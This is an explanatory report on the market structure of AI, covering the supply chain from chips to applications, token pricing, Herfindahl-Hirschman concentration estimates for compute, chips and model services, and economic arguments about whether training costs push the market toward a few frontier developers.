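# Who Decides the Market Structure of AI, and How Policy and Capital Shape It

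## What is the market for AI capability, and what shapes it?

In the market for AI capability, customers pay to use AI systems for cognitive work, such as drafting a contract, repairing a computer program or answering a customer's complaint. Buyers range from students with a monthly subscription to banks that send automated requests all day. The best-known sellers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. All three are frontier developers, companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Frontier developers depend on other firms for chips, data centres and money, and a few companies supply most of each. Whether that continues depends on what particular people decide in boardrooms, ministries, competition authorities and courts.

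Sellers supply AI capability in three ways. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee to use an app or website. Customers with metered access connect their own software to the model and pay for the amount of text it processes. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download and run on their own machines.

Subscriptions also ration computing power. Anthropic's $20-a-month Pro plan and $200-a-month Max 20x plan give access to the same family of models but have different usage limits, according to the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*. Heavy users pay more in total, though often less per unit.

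### One request, from the application to the chip

A lawyer clicks a button in a contract-review program to summarise a lease. The program has no AI model of its own, so it sends the lease and some instructions, together called the prompt, over the internet to a model through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one piece of software to use another. The company behind the program rents the model rather than training or running it, and can change how much it uses from day to day.

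The seller charges by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) attribute the price differences between types of tokens to the computation each requires. Prompt tokens are fairly cheap because the model processes the whole prompt in a single pass. Answer tokens cost more because the model produces them one after another. Some models also generate reasoning tokens before answering, and these cost the most. Text that the seller has already processed and stored, such as instructions that open every request, costs the least.

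Suppose the price is $2 per million prompt tokens and $10 per million answer tokens. Reading a 20,000-token lease then costs 4 cents, and writing a 1,000-token summary costs 1 cent. The maker of the program pays the 5 cents and charges the lawyer a monthly fee.

Those 5 cents go to an inference provider, a firm that runs trained models to answer requests. Sometimes the provider is also the model's developer. Anthropic sells its Claude models through its own API and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it can set terms everywhere because it keeps the parameters private. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model, so specialists such as Together AI and Groq can all offer the same one and must compete on price, speed and reliability. An aggregator may also sit between the customer and the provider. OpenRouter, the leading aggregator, offers hundreds of models through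 a single API. When Demirer and colleagues wrote, it charged customers 5.5 percent on the credits they bought, or about a quarter of a cent on the lawyer's request.

The request arrives at a data centre, where chips already hold the model's parameters in memory. Many of the largest data centres belong to companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers because of the scale of their data centres. Several of them rent out compute, the computing power that models need for training and inference. A developer without enough data centres of its own pays them part of the 5 cents as rent, and it may owe that rent whether or not the lawyer clicks. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars of cloud spending while its customers remain free to leave.

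The calculation runs on a chip that somebody bought long before the lawyer opened the lease. Such purchases are capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets. The money goes to a chip designer, most often Nvidia, which pays TSMC of Taiwan to manufacture the chip. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines from ASML, a Dutch company. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory beside the processor. The supply chain also includes electricity companies and refiners of metals such as gallium. Firms such as Scale AI and Mercor earned their share even earlier, by supplying training data.

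This whole sequence, from chip-making to applications, is the AI supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), divides it into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, data, foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) and applications. A firm is upstream of the firms it supplies and downstream of the firms it buys from.

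Describing AI supply as a chain is a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a network, because one organisation often plays several roles and some links are circular. In supplier financing, for example, a chip or cloud company invests in a customer, and the customer spends the money on the investor's products, so it is no longer clear which of them is upstream.

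### Structure, contestability, integration and foreclosure

Market structure means how many firms sell at a given layer of the AI supply chain, their relative sizes, how hard it is for new firms to enter, and how closely ownership and contracts tie that layer to adjacent ones. This structure differs from layer to layer, so anyone describing "the AI market" usually needs to specify which layer they mean.

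Contestability is how easily a new or smaller firm can take customers from the leaders, which is different from market share. A developer with 80 percent of sales, whose customers could move to a rival in an afternoon, may have less room to raise prices than a developer with 40 percent whose customers have rebuilt their software around its model. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, argues that shares in digital markets can shift abruptly because many products are free, switching is easy and customers often use several services at once. But Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe how a model can become harder to leave as it adapts to a company's users, including their writing style.

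A firm is vertically integrated when it operates at several layers of the supply chain. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that large US technology firms operate in every layer, according to Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains*. Stucke and Ezrachi describe a competitive supply chain as one with many rivals at each layer and no firm at more than one layer.

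That benchmark is stricter than economic theory requires. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites a result that the economist Joseph Spengler published in 1950, now called double marginalisation. If a product costs nothing to make and customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p, an integrated monopolist earns most by charging 50 and selling 50 units. Suppose instead that there are two monopolists, one of which sells an essential input to the other. The upstream firm charges 50 for the input, and the downstream firm adds its own margin, charges 75 and sells only 25 units. Customers pay more, and the two firms together earn 1,875, compared with 2,500 for the integrated firm. If a layer would be a monopoly anyway, integration can therefore leave everyone better off.

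The danger is foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out by denying or worsening their access to an input or to customers. A hyperscaler that trains its own models could charge a competing developer more for compute or put it last in line for new chips. Stucke and Ezrachi report the worry that, as of 2024, OpenAI could not have operated if Microsoft had withheld its cloud. A company that controls a phone's operating system could limit rivals' access to customers by making its own assistant the default.

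A refusal to supply can do far more harm than a high price. Akimitsu shows why, using the standard result that a 1 percent rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the product by 1 percent multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If a metal makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling the metal's price adds about a tenth of a percent to that cost, but the chip can't be made if nobody will sell the metal.

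Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, names contestability and foreclosure as the two main concerns about how competition in AI will develop. The usual measure of concentration captures neither directly.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

That yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To compute it, take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

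HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index runs from near 0, for a market of very many small firms, to 10,000 (100²) for a single firm. If three firms each have a third of the market, the HHI is 3 × 33.33², or about 3,333. If they have 50, 30 and 20 percent instead, it rises to 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, because squaring gives extra weight to the larger firms.

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. A market with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent is about as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal-sized firms. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the merging firms' shares. If the firms with 30 and 20 percent merged, the HHI would rise by 1,200, from 3,800 to 5,000.

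American competition authorities use the thresholds in the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, which class a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In a highly concentrated market, the authorities presume that a merger that adds more than 100 points is likely to enhance market power. Any market with five or fewer firms is highly concentrated on this scale, since five equal firms already score 2,000.

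Small firms have little effect on the index, so it can be estimated even when statistics lump them together as "others". Suppose the last 20 percent in the example belongs to an unknown number of firms. The index then lies between 3,400, if they are all tiny, and 3,800, if there is only one.

A much larger difficulty is deciding what to count. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines turnover, tokens, downloads and web traffic, and finds it hard to get data that are comparable and cover the whole market. For example, a company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers may pay the developer nothing, and the tokens it uses don't appear in anyone's sales figures. Such a model may lead the market in downloads while having almost no share of turnover.

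Even a well-measured HHI doesn't show why a market is concentrated. Akimitsu notes in a literature review that a market can become concentrated because rivals have been shut out or because efficient firms have won customers fairly, and the index is the same in both cases. Aoki would therefore assess market power alongside the entry and growth of new firms, innovation, how often the leading firms change places, customer switching, and access to essential inputs.

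### Four things that can be concentrated

People who call AI "concentrated" may mean any of four things: who owns the equipment, who controls the models, who may use them, or who gains. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found a similar ambiguity in companies' promises to "democratise" AI, which could refer to its use, development, profits or governance. Progress on one of these could set back another.

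More than a billion people use AI models, and a few companies decide how the most popular ones behave, what they cost and when to withdraw them. Somebody who cites the number of users to show that AI use is widespread is not yet disagreeing with somebody who cites the number of companies to show that control is concentrated.

Owning the equipment is also different from controlling the model. A frontier developer can rent all its compute and still control one of the strongest models in the world, while the company that owns the data centers has no say over the model. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone may modify a copy, but only those with enough chips can run a large model quickly.

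Even within one company, control can be separated from the right to profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to register shares for sale to the public, describes a single special share that a company owned by the seven co-founders is to receive. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, but no right to any profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects the majority of the board. Another class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but almost no votes.

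Who uses AI is easily confused with who gains from it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for drug discovery, which could also help someone design a chemical weapon. Even if only a few laboratories may use it, patients everywhere can benefit from the medicines. According to the OECD, a country without its own AI developers can become more productive by adopting foreign models, but it will collect little of the profit from making them. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) expect much of the value of AI subscriptions to go to consumers rather than shareholders, unless the models come to differ much more in quality.

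### The decisions and who takes them

Seven kinds of decision most affect who owns, controls, uses and gains from AI capability. Formal power over these decisions is spread across different actors, and it is narrower than influence. For example, a developer may be free to choose its customers but lack the chips to serve them.

| Decision | Who formally takes it | What it changes most directly |
|---|---|---|
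| How much to invest in data centres, chips and training | Boards and executives of hyperscalers, chip companies and frontier developers, with their investors and lenders | Who owns the equipment |
| Who gets scarce chips | Chip companies, which allocate supply; governments, which license exports | Who owns or can rent compute |
| Whether companies may merge or form close partnerships | The companies, subject to competition authorities and courts | Who controls models and inputs |
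| Whether anyone may download a model | The developer, within the law | Who controls copies of the model |
| Who may use a closed model, at what price and on what terms | The developer and the cloud companies that resell its models, within the law | Who may use the model |
| What AI infrastructure and services the state builds or buys | Legislatures, which vote the money; ministries and agencies, which spend it | Who owns equipment, and which suppliers gain |
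| What safety duties developers must meet | Legislatures and regulators; developers themselves, where the rules are voluntary | Who can afford to develop and release models |

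## How concentrated is the supply of AI today?

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and Nvidia designed the chips that provide about two-thirds of it. Dozens of developers sell models that run on this computing power.

### Who owns the compute

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's quarterly figures show their share rising from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. An Epoch AI newsletter gives a slightly lower figure of about two-thirds. Google owns the most, with roughly a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

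Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, less than any leading American hyperscaler. Their share has been falling while American export controls limit what they may buy. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling may be substantial, but Epoch AI doubts it amounts to the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

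Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so these numbers are estimates. Epoch AI starts with the revenue that chip companies report, works out how many chips they sold, and divides the chips among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. To add up different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit calculations each chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so Epoch AI counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. It repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, then reports the median and the range covering the middle 90 percent of results. For all of Google's own chips together, the median is almost 4 million H100-equivalents and the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million.

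Rated speed is an imperfect measure of useful work because chips have different strengths, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The count also omits Microsoft's and Meta's custom chips, though both companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon. These errors could change a company's share by a few percentage points, but they are unlikely to cost the hyperscalers their lead as a group.

Much of the remaining compute belongs to smaller cloud companies, of which CoreWeave is the largest. Governments outside the United States also support "sovereign AI" projects. According to Epoch AI, these projects made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies rather than states seem to own most of the equipment.

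Ownership is only moderately concentrated on the American HHI scale, even though five hyperscalers have a combined share of 71 percent. Google has about 25 percent and Meta about 10, which leaves roughly 36 for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. If Google is the largest owner and every owner outside the five is smaller than any hyperscaler, the HHI must be between about 1,150 and 1,600.

The same index is far higher for chip designers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million from all designers. Its share was therefore about 65 percent, and Google's was nearly 20. Those two shares alone bring the index to about 4,600. The OECD cites a 90 percent share for Nvidia in 2023, but that figure covers only graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia makes, and excludes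 Google's TPUs. Küsters and Kullas, in *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment*, conclude that Nvidia's dominance has grown since 2024 despite competition from TPUs.

Ownership shares are also a poor measure of how many companies a developer can rent from. Meta, for example, owns a lot of compute but runs no cloud business. In cloud computing as a whole, three providers had 74 percent of the world market in 2023, according to figures the OECD cites.

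### Who uses it

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips that run their models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five frontier developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025, to show who controls it day to day.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents (median) | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
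|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceXAI itself |

The evidence behind these rows varies widely in quality. OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from that capacity, using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, it also estimated the number from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and got 1.64 million, close to the figure in the table.

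The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of its own, although Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, but a rival's estimate is weak evidence. Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories and the rest of the business, so the ranges for them are wide.

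Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, which would make the five developers' share 38 percent. If the delay was six months, only about 12 million were running and the share was about half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the share was "probably" less than half. Much of the remaining compute runs systems that few people have in mind when they worry about AI concentration, such as those that choose advertisements and posts on Instagram.

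That may change. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute each year while the world total tripled. Suppose the two companies start at 20 percent and keep growing at those rates. Their share after *t* years is then

20% × (4/3)^t

which doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80 percent within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and it is: the growth rates come from only a couple of years of data. The arithmetic also has a ceiling. Once the two companies use most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds it, and annual spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion.

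Even if OpenAI and Anthropic used 80 percent of AI compute, they might still rent it rather than own it. Use of compute can shift between companies much faster than ownership. In 2026, for instance, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic, a competitor, a whole data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. That was nearly 2 percent of the compute operating worldwide a few months earlier, and more than many developers have.

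### More models at lower prices

Chinese companies do much better in models than their 5 percent share of compute would suggest, as do many small developers. The OECD's June 2026 brief counts 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over the same period, the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453.

A simple count gives a tiny start-up the same weight as OpenAI, so the OECD also looks at which developers offer the best value, using its "AI Economic Frontier". Each month, its researchers score the text models available through an API on a weighted index of common benchmarks, then find the cheapest model at each level of quality. Suppose one model costs $1 per million tokens and scores 50, and another costs $3 and scores 60. Both are on the frontier because a buyer can't get the same quality for less. A third model that costs $4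 and scores 55 is not, because the $3 model is better and cheaper.

The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically stays there for only a few months. This is good evidence of rivalry, but the count of eight may overstate it, because a developer can reach the frontier with a small, very cheap model that nobody would use for difficult work. Nearly all the leading models also come from the United States or China.

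The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. The index tracks the price of a given level of performance rather than the price of a given product. If a new model does for $2 what used to cost $10, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 80 percent, even if the old model still costs $10.

Buyers who always want the strongest model have benefited less from falling prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted historical list prices into three tiers and estimated how quickly each fell. Prices of economy models halved about every 1.1 years and those of mid-range models about every 1.5 years, but flagship prices showed no steady decline. The flagship finding is based on only twelve prices, so it is suggestive at best. It is compatible with the OECD's result because the flagship tier consists of whatever models developers were selling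 at the top of the range, and those models kept getting better.

A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill. An AI agent plans and carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running programs and checking the results, and the customer pays for the tokens used at each one. The OECD notes that agents can multiply usage by orders of magnitude. After an 80 percent price cut, a task costs more than before if it uses more than five times as many tokens. For example, a question that took 1,000 tokens at $10 per million cost 1 cent, while an agent that uses 100,000 tokens at $2 per million costs 20 cents. The agent may do far more useful work for the money, but a company that budgeted for falling token prices could still overspend badly.

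### The HHI of model services

Du also estimated the HHI for inference services, and found that it fell by more than half in three years.

| Quarter | HHI | Number of equal-sized firms with the same HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| Mid-2024 | 2,650 | 3.8 |
| Early 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

The fall in the index came from OpenAI, whose share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. That drop lowered the index by 3,069 points (65² − 34²), while the growth of its rivals added back about 600. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, grew from nothing to 13 percent within 18 months. The four largest companies still held 81 percent, down from about 95.

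Du describes the market as moderately concentrated in 2026, and suggests that it is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent. But Du counts a market as highly concentrated only above 2,500 points. The American authorities set the threshold at 1,800, so they would still class this market as highly concentrated and apply a presumption against a merger between two sizeable developers.

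The market shares are the bigger problem. Du combined list prices for 318 models on OpenRouter with 62 historical prices and Epoch AI's records of 3,237 models, but had no data on how much customers bought. The shares are therefore proxies, and the paper gives little detail on how they were built. The direction of change is plausible, since OpenAI had few competitors in early 2023 and has many now, but an exact figure such as 2,086 deserves much less confidence.

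### Different measures, different leaders

Better data would help only up to a point, because analysts would still have to choose how to measure market share. Thomas's four measures (revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic) give different leaders and different margins.

Even among the customers of a single company, market shares can differ widely depending on whether they are measured in tokens or spending. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway much like OpenRouter. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic received 61 percent of the money spent on the gateway and processed 32 percent of the tokens. Open-weight models processed nearly as many tokens, 29 percent, but received less than 4 percent of the money, which makes Anthropic more than fifteen times as large by spending.

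OpenAI leads among paying consumers. Egan and colleagues found in American card data that 2.4 percent of consumers paid for an OpenAI product in April 2026, and 0.5 percent paid for an Anthropic product. This doesn't contradict the Vercel result, because Vercel's customers are mostly building software, while the paying cardholders mostly have monthly subscriptions.

Combining the two groups by revenue is unreliable because the companies calculate it differently. When a customer buys $100 of Claude use through a partner's cloud, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and treats the partner's cut as an expense. Until 2026, OpenAI recorded only the $20 it received from a similar sale through Microsoft. Comparing their reported revenues would therefore make Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI, even if customers had spent the same amount on each.

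Download counts give another ranking, but they cover only open-weight models. The analyst firm theCUBE Research counted about two billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, roughly 55 times as many as for models from Moonshot, another Chinese developer, even though Moonshot is prominent at the frontier. Small models account for most downloads. A download may lead to a brief experiment or years of heavy use, and the developer usually can't tell which.

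Web traffic doesn't count customers who connect through an API, because a bank's software can send a million requests a day without anyone visiting a website. A falling market share also doesn't mean that a business is shrinking. ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users when it lost its majority of the chatbot market, according to Hale (2026), *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*.

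Any of these numbers can also go out of date before a competition authority finishes its inquiry. Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue*, warn that a company's current share may be a poor guide to next year's in markets where products change every few months. According to Vercel, DeepSeek had less than 1 percent of tokens on Vercel's gateway in April 2026, but by July only Anthropic had more.

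Competition lawyers normally define a market, calculate shares and then assess market power. Thomas argues that these steps merge into one when nobody can calculate comprehensive shares. An authority then has to examine the effects of competition directly, and Thomas recommends more surveys for that purpose. Customers could be asked, for example, what they would do if their current model became 10 percent more expensive.

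### Is rivalry among models enough?

*Generative AI* (2026), published in November, offers an optimistic reading of this evidence, finding it consistent with effective competition and favoring vigilance over broad, pre-emptive regulation. The consultancy RBB Economics wrote the study for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association of technology and communications companies. The conclusion suits the industry that commissioned the study, so the evidence is worth checking, though this is not a reason to dismiss it.

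CCIA (2026) reports that the lead on a popular coding leaderboard changed 13 times in 22 months, and that 28 companies released more than 90 models in 2025. Start-ups earned 63 percent of AI application revenue that year, up from 36 percent a year earlier, and 78 percent of companies used at least two model families.

These findings support a claim of vigorous rivalry less strongly than they may seem to. All thirteen changes of leader could have been among the same three companies. A start-up that sells an application may also rent its model from a frontier developer, as the maker of the contract-review program did, in which case part of its revenue goes to a much more concentrated layer of the industry.

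On one developer gateway, the combined share of the three largest American model developers fell from about 72 percent in June 2025 to 29 percent in June 2026, according to CCIA. Among consumers, the consultancy Fideres found that the combined usage share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rose from around 85 percent in 2025 to roughly 91 percent in 2026. Both findings can be right because they describe different kinds of customer. A programmer on a gateway can send each request to a different model, and cheap open-weight models attract a great many requests, while most consumers choose an app.

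The OECD agrees with CCIA about much of the recent past, including the falling prices and the turnover among leading models. It is far less confident about the future, because it sees a risk of foreclosure and bundling by the companies that control chips and cloud computing. It notes that search engines and social media also became concentrated over time. The OECD expects the risks to intensify and says an authority that waits too long may find concentration hard to undo, although acting too early could hamper innovation.

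The OECD has the stronger argument on this point. None of CCIA's headline findings concerns the supply of chips or cloud computing, and rivalry among companies that rent from the same few suppliers could end quickly if those suppliers changed their terms. CCIA's evidence does count against the claim that a few companies have already secured lasting control of the market for models.

Among the layers with good figures, chip design is the most clearly concentrated, followed by cloud computing. Model developers face competition, especially in cheaper models, but a handful still collect most of the money. Applications look the least concentrated.

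These figures have other gaps besides the unreported use of open-weight models. The OECD is worried about exclusive deals for training data, but its brief gives no market shares for that layer. Outsiders can only guess how Google divides its compute between its own models and customers such as Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's.

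## Do the costs of AI force the market toward a few providers?

A frontier developer spends heavily on training a model before it sells any access to it, and can then serve each additional customer at little extra cost. If this cost structure leaves room for only one or two developers, then boards, regulators and legislatures can decide little more than which companies those will be.

### The natural-monopoly argument

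Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable AI models tend toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and answering a request costs 1 cent. A developer that answers 10 billion requests has an average cost of 11 cents per request, while one that answers 100 billion has an average cost of 2 cents. The larger developer can charge 5 cents per request and make a good profit, but the smaller one would go out of business at that price.

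Economies of scope strengthen the effect, because a developer can spread the cost of training one model over many industries. The same model can edit a letter, plan a holiday and look for errors in a program. Vipra and Korinek also expected early leaders to benefit from their head start and from the scarcity of data, chips and skilled researchers. They were disputing a Google engineer's claim, in a leaked memo, that neither Google nor OpenAI had significant barriers to protect it. Their argument covered only the most capable models, and they expected intense competition among the rest.

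When Korinek and Vipra first made this argument, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every rival. By the time they revised it in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they counted 16 laboratories with models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The top model would have beaten the runner-up in only 55 percent of comparisons, and the fourth-placed model in 58 percent. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could contest the market.

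Korinek and Vipra still made the cost argument but no longer treated its outcome as settled. A market of a given size can support fewer developers as frontier models become more expensive to develop, but the market also grows as the models become more useful, which makes room for more developers. Spending on compute for the leading systems had been roughly tripling each year, and they thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

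The argument also depends on a low cost per request, which is less safe to assume than it was in 2023. Suppose a request costs 10 cents to answer because the model reasons at length or works through many steps. The average cost is then 20 cents for the smaller developer and 11 cents for the larger one. Size still helps, but the smaller developer's average cost is now less than twice the larger one's, instead of more than five times as high.

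### How many developers can a market hold?

A simple model shows how the race between costs and market size plays out. Suppose that *n* identical developers each decide how much to sell, and the price settles where customers buy all of it. Economists call this Cournot competition. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, each developer earns M/(n + 1)² after paying its running costs. M stands for the size of the market, and doubles if the number of customers doubles. Each developer must also pay a fixed cost, F, to train its model. New developers enter as long as they can cover F, so the number that survive is the largest whole number *n* for which

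M/(n + 1)² ≥ F, or equivalently n ≤ √(M/F) − 1

| Market size (M) | Fixed cost (F) | Earnings of each developer before paying F | Developers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25 | 25 | 3 |
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| 1,600 | 25 | 25 | 7 |

In the first case, three developers just break even. A fourth would reduce each developer's earnings to 16, less than the fixed cost. If the fixed cost then quadruples, only one developer survives, and its margin over running costs is twice what it was with three. If the market quadruples as well, three can break even again.

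The number of developers the market has room for depends only on the ratio of M to F, so even a fast-growing market can become more concentrated. Suppose the market starts with three developers, and training costs triple each year while the market doubles. The market has room for two developers after one year and one after two.

The result also depends on how developers compete. If their models were identical and they all had spare computing power, any of them could win every customer by charging slightly less than the others. Prices would fall to running costs, nobody could recover the cost of training, and only one developer would survive, however large the market was. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought that prices in 2024 looked close to it. A price war is therefore ambiguous evidence about whether the market will stay competitive. It benefits customers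 while it lasts, but the early digital platforms also went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

More developers can survive if their models differ, or if chips are so scarce that nobody can serve the whole market.

### When developers choose their own fixed costs

The fixed cost in the example is a given, like the price of a machine that every firm needs. But AI developers choose how much to spend on training, and they take their rivals into account when they do. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton called this kind of spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is endogenous because firms set it themselves as they compete, and sunk because they can't recover it if they leave the market.

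Suppose each developer has a fixed cost of 25 and can spend another 75 on a better model, which would attract customers from rivals and add 5 percent of M to its earnings. When M is 400, the upgrade brings in only 20, so nobody buys it. When M is 1,600, it brings in 80, so one developer buys it and the others must match it or lose their customers. Once they all have it, nobody has an advantage, but each has a fixed cost of 100. The larger market could have supported seven developers at a fixed cost of 25, but at 100 it supports three, the same number as when M was 400.

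Cheaper chips may not help newcomers either. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) worked out how much a profit-seeking developer of large language models (LLMs) should spend on training as computation becomes cheaper. In one version of their theory, data are plentiful and each improvement in quality adds less than the last to what customers will pay. The most profitable training budget then grows roughly in proportion to the amount of computation a dollar buys. If that amount doubles, the developer trains a model twice as large on twice as much data, which takes four times as much computation and costs twice as much.

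The result reverses if the developer runs out of data, because a much larger model is then of little use. With a fixed stock of data, doubling the computation that a dollar buys halves the best budget.

Hao and Merrill also found that actual training budgets were growing faster than the basic version of their model could justify. To make that growth profitable, they had to assume that the amount customers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality. Rivalry of the kind Sutton described could also explain the growth, but they can't test this with their model because it assumes the AI developer is a monopolist.

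Training budgets escalate this way only if enough customers will pay for a better model or leave a worse one.

### What customers do when a better model appears

A new model can gain users without taking many from rival developers. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and examined three major releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but use of the leading models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta didn't visibly change. Google's fast, cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly overtook all the comparable models without reducing the use of any of them, so it seems to have attracted new demand.

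Customers also sometimes preferred a model that cost more and scored lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60 percent on a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73 percent. Yet Claude was more popular in both of the coding apps that Fradkin examined. Programmers may have valued something the benchmark didn't measure, or Claude may have worked better with their tools.

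Three releases are a small sample, and a simultaneous event, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, could distort the comparison. Demirer and colleagues extended the work to all of 2025 and found similar patterns. Claude 4 Sonnet mainly displaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 did not immediately reduce use of other models, although Google's and Anthropic's shares shrank as total use grew.

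The leading models and providers on OpenRouter changed often in 2025. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60 percent of tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year. If training costs alone decided the winner, the ranking should have been much steadier.

Fewer developers entered the expensive end of the market. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of developers on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, but the number with closed models, whose parameters are private, stayed at 10 from April onward. The newcomers published their models' parameters, and some had adapted an existing model instead of paying to train one from scratch. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek had predicted this split between high barriers at the frontier and plenty of competition behind it.

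Much of the demand is also for models behind the frontier. Demirer and colleagues scored models on an index of benchmarks and found that about 90% of tokens in December 2025 came from models that scored 0.6 or less, when the best available model scored above 0.7. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. A developer that can't afford the next round of spending may therefore still find customers who wouldn't have paid for a better model.

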